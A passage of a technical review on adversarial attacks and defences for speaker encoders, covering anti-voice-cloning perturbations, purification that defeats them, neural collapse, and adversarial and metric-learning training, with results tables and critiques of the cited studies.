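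*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* covers nine combinations of loudspeakers and phones. White-box perturbations for ECAPA-TDNN succeeded almost every time after playback. Those for RawNet3 succeeded 33.5 per cent of the time, or 66.9 per cent when a neural network simulated the playback during the attack. Perturbations computed on the other three encoders succeeded against ECAPA-TDNN 57.8 per cent of the time after playback, or 75.8 per cent with the simulator. The phone was 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker in a soundproof studio, so success rates could be much lower in an ordinary room.

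## Voice-cloning experiments and human listeners

A voice-cloning system also contains a speaker encoder, but it uses the embedding differently from a verification system. It takes a reference recording of the person to imitate, computes the speaker embedding and passes it to a decoder, a network that generates speech in the voice the embedding describes. The words come either from a text (text-to-speech) or from a recording of someone else (voice conversion). In voice conversion, if $E_s$ is the speaker encoder, $E_c$ the network that extracts the words and $D$ the decoder, a reference recording $x$ and a source recording $t$ give the clone

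$$F(t, x) = D\bigl(E_c(t),\, E_s(x)\bigr).$$

Voice cloning allows a second test of adversarial perturbations, because moving an embedding changes a voice that people can listen to instead of the similarity score used in verification. Most of the experiments aim to protect speakers, who perturb their recordings before publishing them so that anyone who tries to clone their voices gets the wrong voice.

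The test works best if the decoder gets information about the voice only from the embedding. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to protect recordings from SeedVC by perturbing its speaker embedding, and failed. SeedVC also takes spectral features directly from the reference recording, so it can copy the voice even when the embedding is wrong.

### Three ways to change a cloned voice

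Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Your Voice*, made what they describe as the first known adversarial attack on voice conversion. The attack uses the clusters in the speaker encoder's embeddings, which are meant to keep speakers apart. If each cluster corresponds to a voice, moving a recording's embedding from speaker A's cluster to speaker B's should make the decoder produce B's voice.

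Their embedding attack takes a recording $x$ by A and a recording $y$ by B, and looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|E_s(x+\delta) - E_s(y)\| - 0.1\,\|E_s(x+\delta) - E_s(x)\|.$$

The first term pulls the embedding towards B's and the second pushes it away from A's. The end-to-end attack uses the same formula but replaces $E_s(\cdot)$ with $F(t,\cdot)$, so it compares the clones' spectrograms instead of the embeddings. The feedback attack passes the clone back through the speaker encoder and moves the embedding $E_s(F(t, x+\delta))$. Both of these attacks must run the decoder at every step, so the embedding attack is faster.

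Huang and colleagues wrote the perturbation as $\delta = \varepsilon \tanh(w)$ and adjusted $w$ for 1,500 steps. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, no entry can change by more than $\varepsilon$. They applied this limit to the spectrogram, so their $\varepsilon$ values of 0.05 and 0.075 aren't comparable with limits on changes to audio samples.

The experiments used two systems that can clone a new speaker's voice from a single recording. One, by Chou and colleagues, has an encoder that was trained together with its decoder on VCTK and outputs 128 numbers. The other, AUTOVC, uses a d-vector encoder that was pretrained on VoxCeleb1 and LibriSpeech and outputs 256 numbers.

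The verifier was a separate d-vector encoder with a threshold of 0.683, which gave an equal error rate of 5.6 per cent on VCTK. Huang and colleagues kept 100 pairs of a reference recording and its clone that this verifier had already matched, so the match rate before the attack was 100 per cent. They aimed each perturbation at a speaker of the opposite gender.

After the embedding attack, the verifier still matched nearly all the perturbed recordings to their speakers but rejected most of the clones made from them. The feedback attack worked best on the Chou model, but both it and the end-to-end attack did poorly on AUTOVC.

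The words and the decoder were the same with and without the perturbation, so only the difference between $E_s(x+\delta)$ and $E_s(x)$ could have changed the clone. The perturbation must have moved the cloning system's embedding far while barely moving the verifier's. AUTOVC's encoder and the verifier are both d-vector networks, so even related encoders can respond very differently to the same perturbation.

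"Barely" may be too strong. The verifier compared each perturbed recording with its own original, so a score above 0.683 shows only that the angle between their embeddings was less than 47 degrees. Huang and colleagues also had to convert the perturbed spectrograms into sound, which may have weakened the perturbation before it reached the verifier. In Marras and colleagues' experiments with master voices, a similar conversion removed more than half of the effect.

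Huang and colleagues computed some perturbations on a retrained copy of the Chou model and applied them to the original. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.075, the clones usually failed, but the verifier still recognised the perturbed recordings. From 0.1 upwards, the verifier began to reject the perturbed recordings too. The verifier's encoder therefore tolerated larger perturbations than the Chou model's encoder did.

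### What listeners heard

A verifier may reject a clone because the voice is different, or because the clone sounds like the right person but contains something that causes the verifier to make an error. Listeners can distinguish these cases. They can also judge whether a perturbed recording still sounds like its speaker, which shows whether the perturbation changed the voice or only the encoder's embedding of it.

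Huang and colleagues played listeners 50 of the 100 recordings, each paired with its perturbed version or with a clone. Six people judged each pair "same" or "different" and said whether they were sure. The researchers then discarded the most extreme vote at each end for every pair, leaving 200 votes per condition. Ranges in the table cover perturbations computed on the cloning system itself and on a substitute.

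| What listeners compared with the original recording | Vote counted | Chou model | AUTOVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed recording | Same speaker, sure | 70–78% | 85–90% |
| Clone of the perturbed recording | Different speaker, sure | 41–58% | 54–68% |
| Clone of the original recording | Same speaker, sure or unsure | at least 82% | about 27% |

The results for the Chou model support the intended explanation, that the perturbation changes the embedding without changing the voice much, and the decoder then turns the wrong embedding into a voice that people hear as different. Listeners judged the unprotected clone to be a different speaker in no more than 18 per cent of votes, but in at least 41 per cent they were sure that the clone of the perturbed recording was a different speaker. Most listeners still thought the perturbed recording sounded like the right person.

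Listeners judged AUTOVC's unprotected clones to be a different speaker in about 73 per cent of votes, so most of the votes against its protected clones might have been the same without any perturbation. The AUTOVC test shows that the perturbed recordings still sounded like their speaker, but its apparently stronger results can't show that the perturbation changed the clone's voice.

Huang and colleagues suggest that their verifier, which accepted all of these unprotected clones, didn't match human perception well. Chen and colleagues compared encoders with listeners and similarly found that a low error rate did not ensure that an encoder matched people's judgments of which speakers sound alike.

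Discarding extreme votes also makes agreement look stronger. If five people are sure two voices are the same and one is sure they differ, the procedure removes the one dissenting vote and one of the five others, which raises agreement from 83 to 100 per cent. This probably doesn't explain the large change for the Chou model, but it makes the exact percentages hard to compare with those from other listening tests.

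Listeners weren't asked whether the clone sounded like speaker B, the intended target, so their votes show that the voice moved away from A but not that it reached B. Because B was of the opposite gender, even a partial move would have been easy to hear.

### Protecting recordings from newer systems

In *AntiFake*, Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023) computed each perturbation on several speaker encoders together to protect recordings from unfamiliar cloning systems. They tested five speech synthesizers and claimed a protection rate above 95 per cent, even for systems that the method had not used. On their code page, they also report that random noise from the same distribution was less effective than the optimised perturbations.

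Fan and colleagues later tested AntiFake on six cloning systems with two verifiers. For the four systems whose encoders AntiFake had used, the verifiers accepted at most 5.9 per cent of the clones. For the other two, OpenVoice and SeedVC, they accepted between 33 and 46 per cent. Different systems and thresholds may explain some of the gap from the original claim, but protection was clearly weaker against unfamiliar systems, probably partly because SeedVC uses spectral features directly.

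In *CloneShield*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) started with one perturbation shared by several recordings and then adjusted it for each recording to make it less audible. They tested three text-to-speech systems and measured similarity to the original with Pyannote's encoder. These are the results for LibriSpeech, with five recordings sharing each starting perturbation:

| Cloning system | Signal-to-noise ratio | Similarity, protected recording | Similarity, clone | Wrong characters, unprotected clone | Wrong characters, protected clone |
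|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | 10.1 dB | 0.93 | 0.08 | 7% | 85% |
| XTTSv2 | 14.7 dB | 0.87 | 0.26 | 15% | 20% |
| IndexTTS | 14.5 dB | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.1% | 16% |

The similarities to the protected recordings show how far the perturbations moved the separate encoder's embedding, which was unclear from Huang and colleagues' match rates. The embedding turned by about 22 degrees for the perturbations made for YourTTS and 37 degrees for those made for IndexTTS. Both movements are too large to ignore, though a verifier with an ordinary threshold would probably still accept the recordings.

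The clones moved much farther. The YourTTS clones were largely unintelligible to a speech recogniser, so their low similarity shows that the perturbation disrupted the decoder, but not necessarily that it moved the embedding into another speaker's cluster. The XTTSv2 clones are better evidence of a changed voice because a recogniser could still transcribe most of their speech.

The perturbations were also loud. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, a perturbation has a tenth of the energy of the speech, whereas many successful white-box attacks on verification used ratios above 30 decibels. Li and colleagues asked 60 listeners to rate audio quality on a scale from 1 to 5. The original recordings averaged 3.10 and the protected ones 2.80, a small difference despite the low signal-to-noise ratios.

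The clones of protected recordings averaged 0.20, which is impossible on that scale. Some listeners may have used zero, or the researchers may have processed the scores incorrectly. An automatic quality predictor also gave these clones a low average, 0.32, so they probably sounded bad. But the listeners rated quality rather than identity, and a clone that sounds terrible can still resemble the speaker.

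### Background noise in place of a hidden perturbation

In *SceneGuard*, Sang and Liu (2025) used audible background sounds instead of trying to hide the perturbation. The sounds suit the recording, such as airport noise, and are 10 to 20 decibels below the speech. To make the recording's ECAPA-TDNN embedding less similar to the original's, their method adjusts the noise's overall volume and a mask that raises and lowers the noise over time. A penalty keeps the mask smooth.

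The similarity fell only to 0.945, which means the embedding turned by 19 degrees. Gaussian noise in the same range of signal-to-noise ratios turned it by about 15 degrees. Bai and colleagues' white-box perturbations were at least 10 decibels fainter, yet they made most impostors score above the threshold on the same kind of encoder. SceneGuard mainly controls when the noise is loud, while an unrestricted perturbation can follow the gradient in every sample. This fits the earlier calculation that a perturbation's direction matters far more than its loudness.

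Sang and Liu present the method as protection against people who train cloning systems on someone's recordings, but they measured the drop in embedding similarity instead of training such a system. In a separate test, they gave protected reference recordings to an existing cloning system. The share of clones with a similarity above 0.7 fell from 20.0 to 13.3 per cent, equivalent to a drop from three in 15 to two in 15.

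They also argue that filtering strengthens the protection, because removing frequencies above 3,400 Hz lowered the similarity to 0.704. But the same filter would lower the similarity of an unprotected recording, and their comparison doesn't include one. The experiment also had no listeners, so it can't show whether any of the clones sounded less like the speaker.

### Hiding the perturbation under speech

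*Silence-the-Mimic*, by Xu (2026), returns to perturbations that people shouldn't notice. It uses auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. For each time and frequency, a model of hearing calculates how loud a sound can be before a listener should hear it. After every optimisation step, the method cuts the perturbation back to a limit based on this threshold. It also allows a small change to the audible parts of the spectrogram, so the perturbation may still be audible.

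Xu tested 500 VCTK recordings with four cloning systems. The table shows the percentages of clones that two verifiers rejected. Xu ran AntiFake for its standard 1,000 steps but adjusted the weight it gives to audio quality.

| Cloning system | Xu's method, ECAPA-TDNN | Xu's method, Pyannote | AntiFake, ECAPA-TDNN | AntiFake, Pyannote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS | 95.4% | 68.8% | 72.6% | 48.4% |
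| FreeVC | 98.8% | 94.4% | 77.2% | 69.4% |
| QuickVC | 99.6% | 98.8% | 51.2% | 41.2% |
| TriAAN-VC | 65.6% | 43.4% | 67.2% | 46.0% |

The advantage of Xu's method over AntiFake depends on AntiFake's quality setting. With 500 steps and less weight on quality, AntiFake achieved rejection rates of 95 to 100 per cent on ECAPA-TDNN for all four systems. However, an automatic predictor then rated its recordings much lower for sound quality, giving those made for FreeVC 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.80 for Xu's. The new method therefore mainly improves the trade-off between protection and sound quality.

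Xu doesn't compare these rates with those for unprotected clones. However, ECAPA-TDNN rejected only 3.3 per cent of the FreeVC clones when AntiFake gave the most weight to quality. Unprotected FreeVC clones would therefore probably pass most of the time, and nearly all of the 98.8 per cent must be due to the perturbation. TriAAN-VC has no similarly low figure, so some of its clones may have failed even without protection.

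The two verifiers gave substantially different results for GPT-SoVITS. At least a quarter of its clones failed on ECAPA-TDNN but passed on Pyannote, and a listening test could have shown which result was closer to what people hear. Xu used only automatic measures of quality, so we don't know whether the clones sounded like different people or whether listeners would notice the perturbations.

Targeting a real speaker also improved the predicted quality of the protected recordings. Xu's method normally moves each embedding towards another person's. When it only pushed the embedding away from the original, ECAPA-TDNN rejected 99.2 per cent of FreeVC clones, about as many as with a target, but predicted quality fell from 3.80 to 3.38. Xu attributes this to the targeted version keeping embeddings within the region that real speech occupies. Another possibility is that the untargeted objective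 keeps rewarding a larger distance even after the clone has failed, so the perturbation continues to grow.

Xu tested perturbations on ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning service, after computing them only on three other systems. Verifiers rejected an average of 71.5 per cent of the clones, compared with 81.8 per cent for AntiFake, but Xu's recordings had much better predicted quality (3.37 compared with 2.30).

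### Whether protection survives purification

A cloner can process a suspicious recording before using it. Xu tried four simple kinds of processing on recordings protected from FreeVC: reducing the audio to 8 bits, lowering its sampling rate, filtering it, and rebuilding it from a mel spectrogram. ECAPA-TDNN still rejected 91 to 100 per cent of the clones. But a protection that survives simple processing may fail against a stronger method, as Fan and colleagues found with earlier protections.

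The researchers tested AntiFake, VoiceGuard and Huang and colleagues' embedding attack on recordings from 25 LibriSpeech speakers. VoiceGuard also perturbs the waveform, using a model of hearing to limit audible changes. They kept 739 clones that had passed at least one of two verifiers before protection. Many simple processing methods helped the cloner very little, with average acceptance rates between 4 and 22 per cent.

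AudioPure, an existing purification method, was far more effective. It adds noise to the recording and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into speech in small steps. Removing the noise also removes much of the perturbation. Fan and colleagues' own method, PhonePuRe, then restores detail with a second diffusion model, guided by the average spectrum of each speech sound.

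The table gives the average percentages of clones accepted by the x-vector verifier, followed by those for the d-vector verifier.

| Protection | No purification | AudioPure | PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15.2 / 16.4 | 40.1 / 45.1 | 66.0 / 76.2 |
| Huang and colleagues' embedding attack | 10.8 / 10.8 | 73.4 / 77.7 | 75.0 / 86.1 |
| VoiceGuard | 3.6 / 3.9 | 65.6 / 71.2 | 72.3 / 83.0 |

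The protections can't be compared fairly using the first column, because Fan and colleagues adjusted the strength of the last two for each cloning system until fewer than about 20 per cent of clones passed. They also left out SeedVC for those two because neither worked on it. The increase after purification is much clearer. With PhonePuRe, at least 66 per cent of clones passed on average, whichever protection was used.

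The embeddings show why AudioPure was only partly successful. After this purification, each speaker's recordings clustered together again, but the clusters were closer to one another than those of the original recordings, and the embeddings were still some distance from their original positions. This might be good enough for identification, which only requires finding the nearest centroid, but cloning requires a more accurate embedding because the decoder reproduces whatever voice the embedding describes. PhonePuRe's second model moved the embeddings closer to their original positions, and more clones passed.

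Fan and colleagues trained that model only to restore ordinary recordings after purification. It also worked on protected recordings because purification makes the two kinds similar. The embedding's displacement must therefore depend largely on fine details that a diffusion model can replace without losing the speaker's voice.

They also asked 20 listeners to compare the speakers' original recordings with clones of unprotected, protected and purified recordings, collecting 800 judgements. Clones of purified recordings sounded more like the speaker than clones of protected ones, and PhonePuRe gave a closer resemblance than the existing purification methods. The verifier results therefore at least partly reflect a real change in the cloned voice. The test mixed all the protections and cloning systems, so it doesn't show how well each protection worked for listeners.

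A protector who expects purification can account for it when computing the perturbation. Fan and colleagues tried this with Huang and colleagues' attack and the voice-conversion system DiffVC. Exact gradients through their diffusion models need too much memory, so one version calculated gradients as if the purifier left the recording unchanged, and another calculated them only through the first stage. After PhonePuRe was applied to recordings with these perturbations, more than 80 per cent of the clones still passed the d-vector verifier.

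These attacks were approximate, and Fan and colleagues note that researchers have already defeated diffusion-based purification of images with better methods. Similar methods might protect speech better, but they would help only with recordings that speakers haven't yet published, since a cloner can keep an old recording and try each new purifier on it.

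## Experiments that change the training or clean the input

It is easiest to test whether tight clusters protect a network when the clusters are nearly perfect. Image classifiers can form such clusters if training continues long after they stop making mistakes on their training images. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described this phenomenon, called it neural collapse and claimed that it helps against adversarial attacks. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested that claim by attacking collapsed networks.

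### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is a change in the embeddings of the last layer before the classifier as training continues. The embedding of every training image converges to $\mu_c$, the average embedding of its class $c$. If $\mu_G$ is the average over all classes and $C$ is the number of classes, the vectors $\mu_c - \mu_G$ become equally long, and the cosine between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$, the limit on average separation derived earlier.

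The classifier's class vectors come to point in the same directions as these averages, and the network ends up assigning each input to the class with the nearest average.

With three classes the averages form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron. With ten, every pair is 96.4 degrees apart.

Su and colleagues measured the scatter within classes by the trace of $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\Sigma_W$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the embeddings around their class averages and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the covariance of those averages. Unlike the plain variance ratio, this measure counts scatter only along directions in which the class averages differ.

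The researchers trained two convolutional networks, a VGG and a ResNet, on small photographs from CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. On the CIFAR photographs, the main attack used ten steps of projected gradient descent and changed each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels.

### Perturbed images leap to another cluster

The collapsed networks classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, but the attack reduced their accuracy on the same images to zero. In a collapsed network with ten classes, an embedding has to turn about 48 degrees away from its own class average before it is closer to another class's average. The attack turned every embedding by roughly that much or more.

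When Su and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8 levels, the measures of cluster collapse stayed almost the same, even though this noise has at least as much energy as the attack on average. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation aligned with the gradient can change a score up to 55 times as much as random noise of the same size typically does. For three seconds of speech, the figure was 219.

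Su and colleagues found that the perturbed images' embeddings landed close to the direction of another class's average, which they call cluster leaping. When they grouped the images by the networks' wrong answers, each group's average embedding pointed in nearly the same direction as the average for the unaltered images in that class. The attack was designed only to make the networks miss the right class, so the embeddings could have ended up anywhere outside their own clusters.

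Untargeted attacks favour some wrong classes over others, which makes the groups of perturbed images uneven. Su and colleagues therefore ran a targeted attack that pushed each class towards the next one in a circle, and it succeeded every time. The groups' average embeddings again had nearly equal angles between them, but their lengths varied, and the individual embeddings were more scattered than those of unaltered images. A speaker encoder that scales its embeddings to length one would remove the differences in length but keep the change of direction.

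### Resistance with and without collapse

Adversarial training replaces each training image with a perturbed version computed against the current network. Su and colleagues trained networks this way until they classified all the training images correctly, perturbed or not. These networks also collapsed, and the averages of the unaltered and perturbed images formed the same simplex, though the perturbed images scattered more widely around it.

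Ordinary and adversarial training therefore arranged the unaltered training images similarly, but the ordinarily trained networks failed on every perturbed image and the adversarially trained ones failed on none. The boundary distance $d$ was about the same in both, so the difference must come mainly from the local sensitivity $K$.

A third method, TRADES, keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered image $x$ and adds a penalty if a perturbed copy $\bar{x}$ changes the predicted probabilities:

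$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) + \beta\, L_{\text{KL}}(f(x), f(\bar{x})).$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss and $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. Su and colleagues set the weight $\beta$ to 6. Training drove both terms towards zero, but the embeddings didn't collapse. The measures of departure from collapse were about ten times as large as after adversarial training, and the class averages didn't form a simplex.

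Compact, evenly spaced clusters are therefore not sufficient for resistance, since ordinary training produced them but the model was not resistant. They aren't necessary either, because TRADES produced resistance without them. The experiments don't rule out that compactness helps somewhat when sensitivity is held constant, because the three training methods changed both compactness and sensitivity.

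The perfect resistance after adversarial training also held only for the training images, and accuracy on perturbed test images was below 40 per cent. The test images did not collapse into tight clusters after ordinary training, and they were even farther from doing so after adversarial training.

Su and colleagues also looked at the earlier layers of the ordinary networks. A classifier that chose the nearest class average in an early layer got about 40 per cent of the perturbed images right, while the full network got none. The attack targeted the network's final output, so a new attack on the early layer might well defeat this classifier. But the result suggests that the displacement grows as the image passes through the network, and the input to the last layers may still contain much of the information needed for the right answer.

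### From ten classes to thousands of speakers

A speaker encoder can't reproduce this geometry exactly. A simplex with $C$ corners needs $C-1$ dimensions, so a 192-dimensional embedding has room for at most 193 speakers, but VoxCeleb2's development set has 5,994. With that many vectors in 192 dimensions, the typical size of the cosine between two of them is at least 0.07. This is close to a right angle, so a good encoder can come fairly close to the ideal spacing.

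The more important difference is that a deployed encoder compares people who weren't in its training set. Collapse didn't extend even to new images of the training classes, and new speakers are a harder case. This makes the negative result more relevant to speech. Near-perfect clusters didn't protect the images that formed them, so there is little reason to expect looser clusters to protect new speakers' recordings.

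Cluster leaping probably carries over at least partly. In the white-box experiments on ECAPA-TDNN, most perturbed impostor recordings scored higher than genuine ones, as we would expect if their embeddings fell well inside the target's region. But nobody in those experiments measured the angle between the perturbed embeddings and the target's centroid.

The success of adversarial training is less certain to transfer, because much of it disappeared on new images. Experiments with metric losses, the family that includes the triplet and GE2E losses, give a better idea of what happens with new classes.

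### Adding perturbed images to a triplet loss

Clusters may protect better if the training loss also controls where perturbed examples fall. In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) started from maps of a CIFAR-10 network's embeddings. Perturbed truck images that the network misclassified as birds lay in the middle of the bird cluster. After adversarial training, most still lay inside it. The maps compress many dimensions into two and distort distances, but they agree with the angles that Su and colleagues later measured.

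Mao and colleagues then added a triplet loss to adversarial training, with a perturbed image as the anchor, an unaltered image of the same class as the positive and an unaltered image of another class as the negative. They chose the negative nearest to the anchor in the batch rather than a random one.

The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. In the last column, the attacker gets 20 random starting points. Logit pairing, an earlier method, trains the network to give similar outputs for an image and its perturbed copy.

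| Training | Unaltered images | 20-step attack | 20-step attack, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 87.14 | 45.72 | 45.21 |
| Logit pairing | 89.79 | 48.50 | 45.98 |
| Adversarial with triplets, random negative | 81.02 | 49.94 | 45.55 |
| Adversarial with triplets, nearest negative | 86.21 | 51.59 | 50.03 |

Most of the resistance comes from training on perturbed images. The triplet term with the nearest negative adds about five percentage points, but lowers accuracy on unaltered images by one point compared with plain adversarial training. With a random negative, the advantage nearly vanishes once the attacker can try 20 starting points. The advantage of logit pairing, which has no term that pushes perturbed images away from other classes, nearly vanishes too. Geometry therefore helped when the loss separated perturbed images from the cluster they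 were about to enter.

All of these methods substantially reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Even the best of them misclassified about 14 per cent of these images, compared with 5 per cent after ordinary training.

### Metric learning with unseen classes

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained models on half of the classes in each collection and tested them on the other half. Testing on classes absent from training is much closer to speaker verification. One collection, SOP, contains 120,053 photographs of 22,634 products from online listings, so its test half has more classes than VoxCeleb2 has speakers.

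Their network is a ResNet that outputs embeddings of 128 numbers, scaled to length one. They trained it with the triplet loss and with the contrastive loss, which pulls the embeddings of two images together if the images belong to the same class and pushes them apart otherwise.

With such losses, the effect of a perturbation depends on which other images are in the batch. Perturbing every image at once would take too much compute, and perturbed negatives that come very close to the anchor can make training unstable. Panum and colleagues therefore perturbed only the positives, using a fast one-step attack to move each one away from its anchor, so that minimizing the loss meant pulling it back.

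The table shows the percentage of images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class. The attack took five steps and changed each colour value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Loss | Ordinary training, unaltered | Ordinary training, attacked | Robust training, unaltered | Robust training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Contrastive | 71.8 | 0.7 | 66.7 | 53.6 |
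| Products | Triplet | 69.6 | 0.2 | 64.0 | 39.3 |
| Cars | Contrastive | 74.0 | 1.4 | 72.1 | 35.7 |
| Cars | Triplet | 74.0 | 0.7 | 71.9 | 36.2 |
| Birds | Contrastive | 59.1 | 3.9 | 58.2 | 20.3 |
| Birds | Triplet | 59.3 | 4.0 | 53.4 | 16.9 |

Robust training helped with every loss and dataset, although the network had never seen the test classes. This is the best evidence here that an encoder can learn resistance that extends to new identities. Performance on unaltered images fell by one to six percentage points.

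However, a five-step attack is a weak test, since attacks on ECAPA-TDNN were still getting stronger after 50 steps. Longer attacks would probably lower some of the figures in the last column.

Panum and colleagues also trained a network to map two artificial classes to points on a circle, where they could see each embedding move. Perturbations shifted the embeddings much less after robust training. This supports the idea that the training works by reducing sensitivity. They even formulated a loss that penalises sensitivity directly, by adding the largest distance that any permitted perturbation can move the embedding:

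$$\lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|.$$

This term contains no other classes and no clusters. It is the quantity that ordinary speaker losses leave out.

### An ensemble and a failed adaptation

Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, considered a harder problem, in which a system groups unlabelled images and the attacker can perturb all of them. A program that works out who spoke when in a long recording lacks the untouched enrolment recording that is normally available for verifying a speaker.

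Ke trained several networks together, each on a different part of the data, using perturbations computed against the whole group. The networks then voted on each image. On the bird photographs, the share of attacked images whose top match was the right class was 7.16 per cent without a defence, 17.98 with adversarial training and 24.02 with the ensemble. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed, from 53.27 per cent without a defence to 53.24 with adversarial training and 52.78 with the ensemble. The attacker could change colour values by 8 of 255 levels, about three times the limit that Panum and colleagues used.

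The voting may exaggerate the benefit. Ke chose it partly because an attacker can't compute gradients through a vote, but they could replace the vote with an average of the networks' outputs and compute gradients through that. Three networks trained separately reached 17.91 per cent with the same vote, so training them together added about six points.

On In-Shop, a collection of clothing photographs, Ke's adaptation of TRADES to metric learning raised the match rate for unaltered images from 60.97 to 63.37 per cent and improved the measures of clustering. Surprisingly, it lowered the match rate under attack from 16.25 to 11.36 per cent. On the bird photographs, the same method improved both clustering and resistance to attack.

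The way the perturbations were computed may be partly to blame. Ke's printed formula for the attack starts at the unaltered image and measures how far the perturbed embedding is from the original. Like Yao and colleagues' angular loss, this objective may provide no useful gradient at the starting point. If so, without a small random change to the image first, the network would have trained on images that were hardly perturbed.

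### Adversarial training of a speaker model

In *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020) used adversarial training to defend the kind of network that Jati and colleagues had attacked. They kept the 251 LibriSpeech speakers and a perturbation limit of 0.002 per sample, and tested on recordings held out from training.

Their hybrid method looks for perturbations that do well on three objectives at once. The first is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the gap between the right speaker's score and the highest score for any other speaker, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The third, called feature scattering, doesn't use speaker labels. It compares the network's outputs for a whole batch of recordings before and after perturbation, and finds the way of matching one set to the other that gives the smallest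 total distance, where the distance between two outputs is one minus their cosine similarity. The network then trains on the original and perturbed recordings with equal weight.

These are the accuracies in per cent. The attacks in the last three columns take 40 steps.

| Training | Unaltered | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent | Carlini-Wagner | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
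| Ordinary | 99.55 | 6.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On one-step perturbations | 97.64 | 57.04 | 9.59 | 12.37 | 77.50 |
| On projected gradient descent | 97.30 | 88.78 | 75.55 | 75.34 | 96.35 |
| On feature scattering | 96.12 | 82.85 | 53.19 | 32.54 | 96.47 |
| Hybrid | 97.68 | 90.06 | 78.84 | 78.52 | 96.67 |

Most of the gain comes from training on any good iterative attack, and the hybrid objective adds about three points. The choice of attack makes a much larger difference. The network trained on feature scattering alone resisted that attack almost perfectly but identified only a third of the recordings under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Feature scattering moves embeddings away from where they started without regard to where the wrong speakers are, which evidently left the network unprotected in many of the directions that lead to misidentification.

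Hybrid training raised the error rate on unaltered recordings from 0.45 to 2.32 per cent, which means about five times as many mistakes in normal use. The increase is small compared with the gain under attack.

Pal and colleagues checked whether the network had only become hard to attack using gradients, a common reason a defence looks better than it is. Perturbations transferred from other networks did less damage than those computed on the network itself, iterative attacks did more damage than one-step attacks, and accuracy approached zero under much larger perturbations. Accuracy also stayed fairly stable when the attack went from 10 to 100 steps. These results suggest real resistance, but only to perturbations of roughly the size used in training.

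The attacker in these tests also knew everything about the trained network, so the results did not depend on keeping the defence secret. But every test speaker was also a training speaker, and Pal and colleagues left speaker verification for later work. The resistance of Su and colleagues' networks fell sharply on new images, so these figures could overstate the resistance for people who enrol after training.

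### Comparing losses under attack

The cleanest test for speech would be to train the same speaker encoder separately with several losses, using only unperturbed recordings, and then attack each version. None of the speaker studies discussed so far did this. The 35 combinations of model and loss that Chen and colleagues trained would be a good starting point, but they compared them on error rates and agreement with listeners.

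The nearest equivalent is Panum and colleagues' image experiment. After ordinary training with either the contrastive or the triplet loss, accuracy under attack was so close to zero on products, cars and birds that we can't rank the two losses. On a fourth collection, of website screenshots, the triplet loss gave higher accuracy than the contrastive loss on unaltered images (81.9 compared with 78.2 per cent) but lower accuracy under attack (20.8 compared with 35.7 per cent). The loss can therefore affect resistance even without adversarial training, and accuracy on unaltered images doesn't reliably predict which loss is more resistant.

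Joshi and colleagues trained an x-vector system using AAM-softmax with a training margin of 0.3, then adapted it to 40 LibriSpeech speakers with a training margin of 0.9 (52 degrees), which is far larger than usual. They still found the undefended system extremely vulnerable to iterative attacks. They did not attack a version with a smaller training margin, so the larger one may have helped a little, but it clearly didn't make the system secure.

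A good comparison would find the smallest successful perturbation for the same recordings under each loss. It would also measure how far each embedding started from the boundary and how quickly it moved as the perturbation grew, since a loss could change either.

### Rebuilding the recording

A defender can also keep the encoder unchanged and clean each recording before encoding it, to try to return its embedding to the speaker's own cluster. Diffusion models partly did this in the voice-cloning experiments, and verification should need less precision than cloning.

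Joshi and colleagues compared four such defences in 2021. Randomized smoothing adds noise. Defense-GAN searches for a generated spectrogram that closely resembles the input, on the assumption that the generator can produce clean speech but not the perturbation. A variational autoencoder compresses the spectrogram and rebuilds it, which should preserve the main features and lose small changes. A vocoder generates a new waveform from the recording's mel spectrogram.

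Joshi and colleagues tested all four defences only against attackers who knew about the defence. If $m$ is the cleaning step, such an attacker needs the gradient of the loss at $f(m(x))$ with respect to the original recording $x$. The attacker can calculate this gradient exactly for the autoencoder and the vocoder. Defense-GAN's search isn't differentiable, so the attacker runs it normally but calculates the gradient as if $m(x)$ were equal to $x$. They also tried this approximation on the autoencoder and the vocoder, to represent an attacker who doesn't have those models' weights.

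The vocoder combined with smoothing did best, averaging 93 per cent accuracy compared with 52 per cent for the undefended system. The undefended average is so high because it includes weak attacks. The improvement was more than 90 percentage points against the Carlini-Wagner attack and against iterative attacks with limits above 0.001 per sample, so accuracy against these must have risen from below 10 to above 90 per cent. The test used only 1,283 recordings, and the attacks were untargeted.

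### The mask diffusion detector

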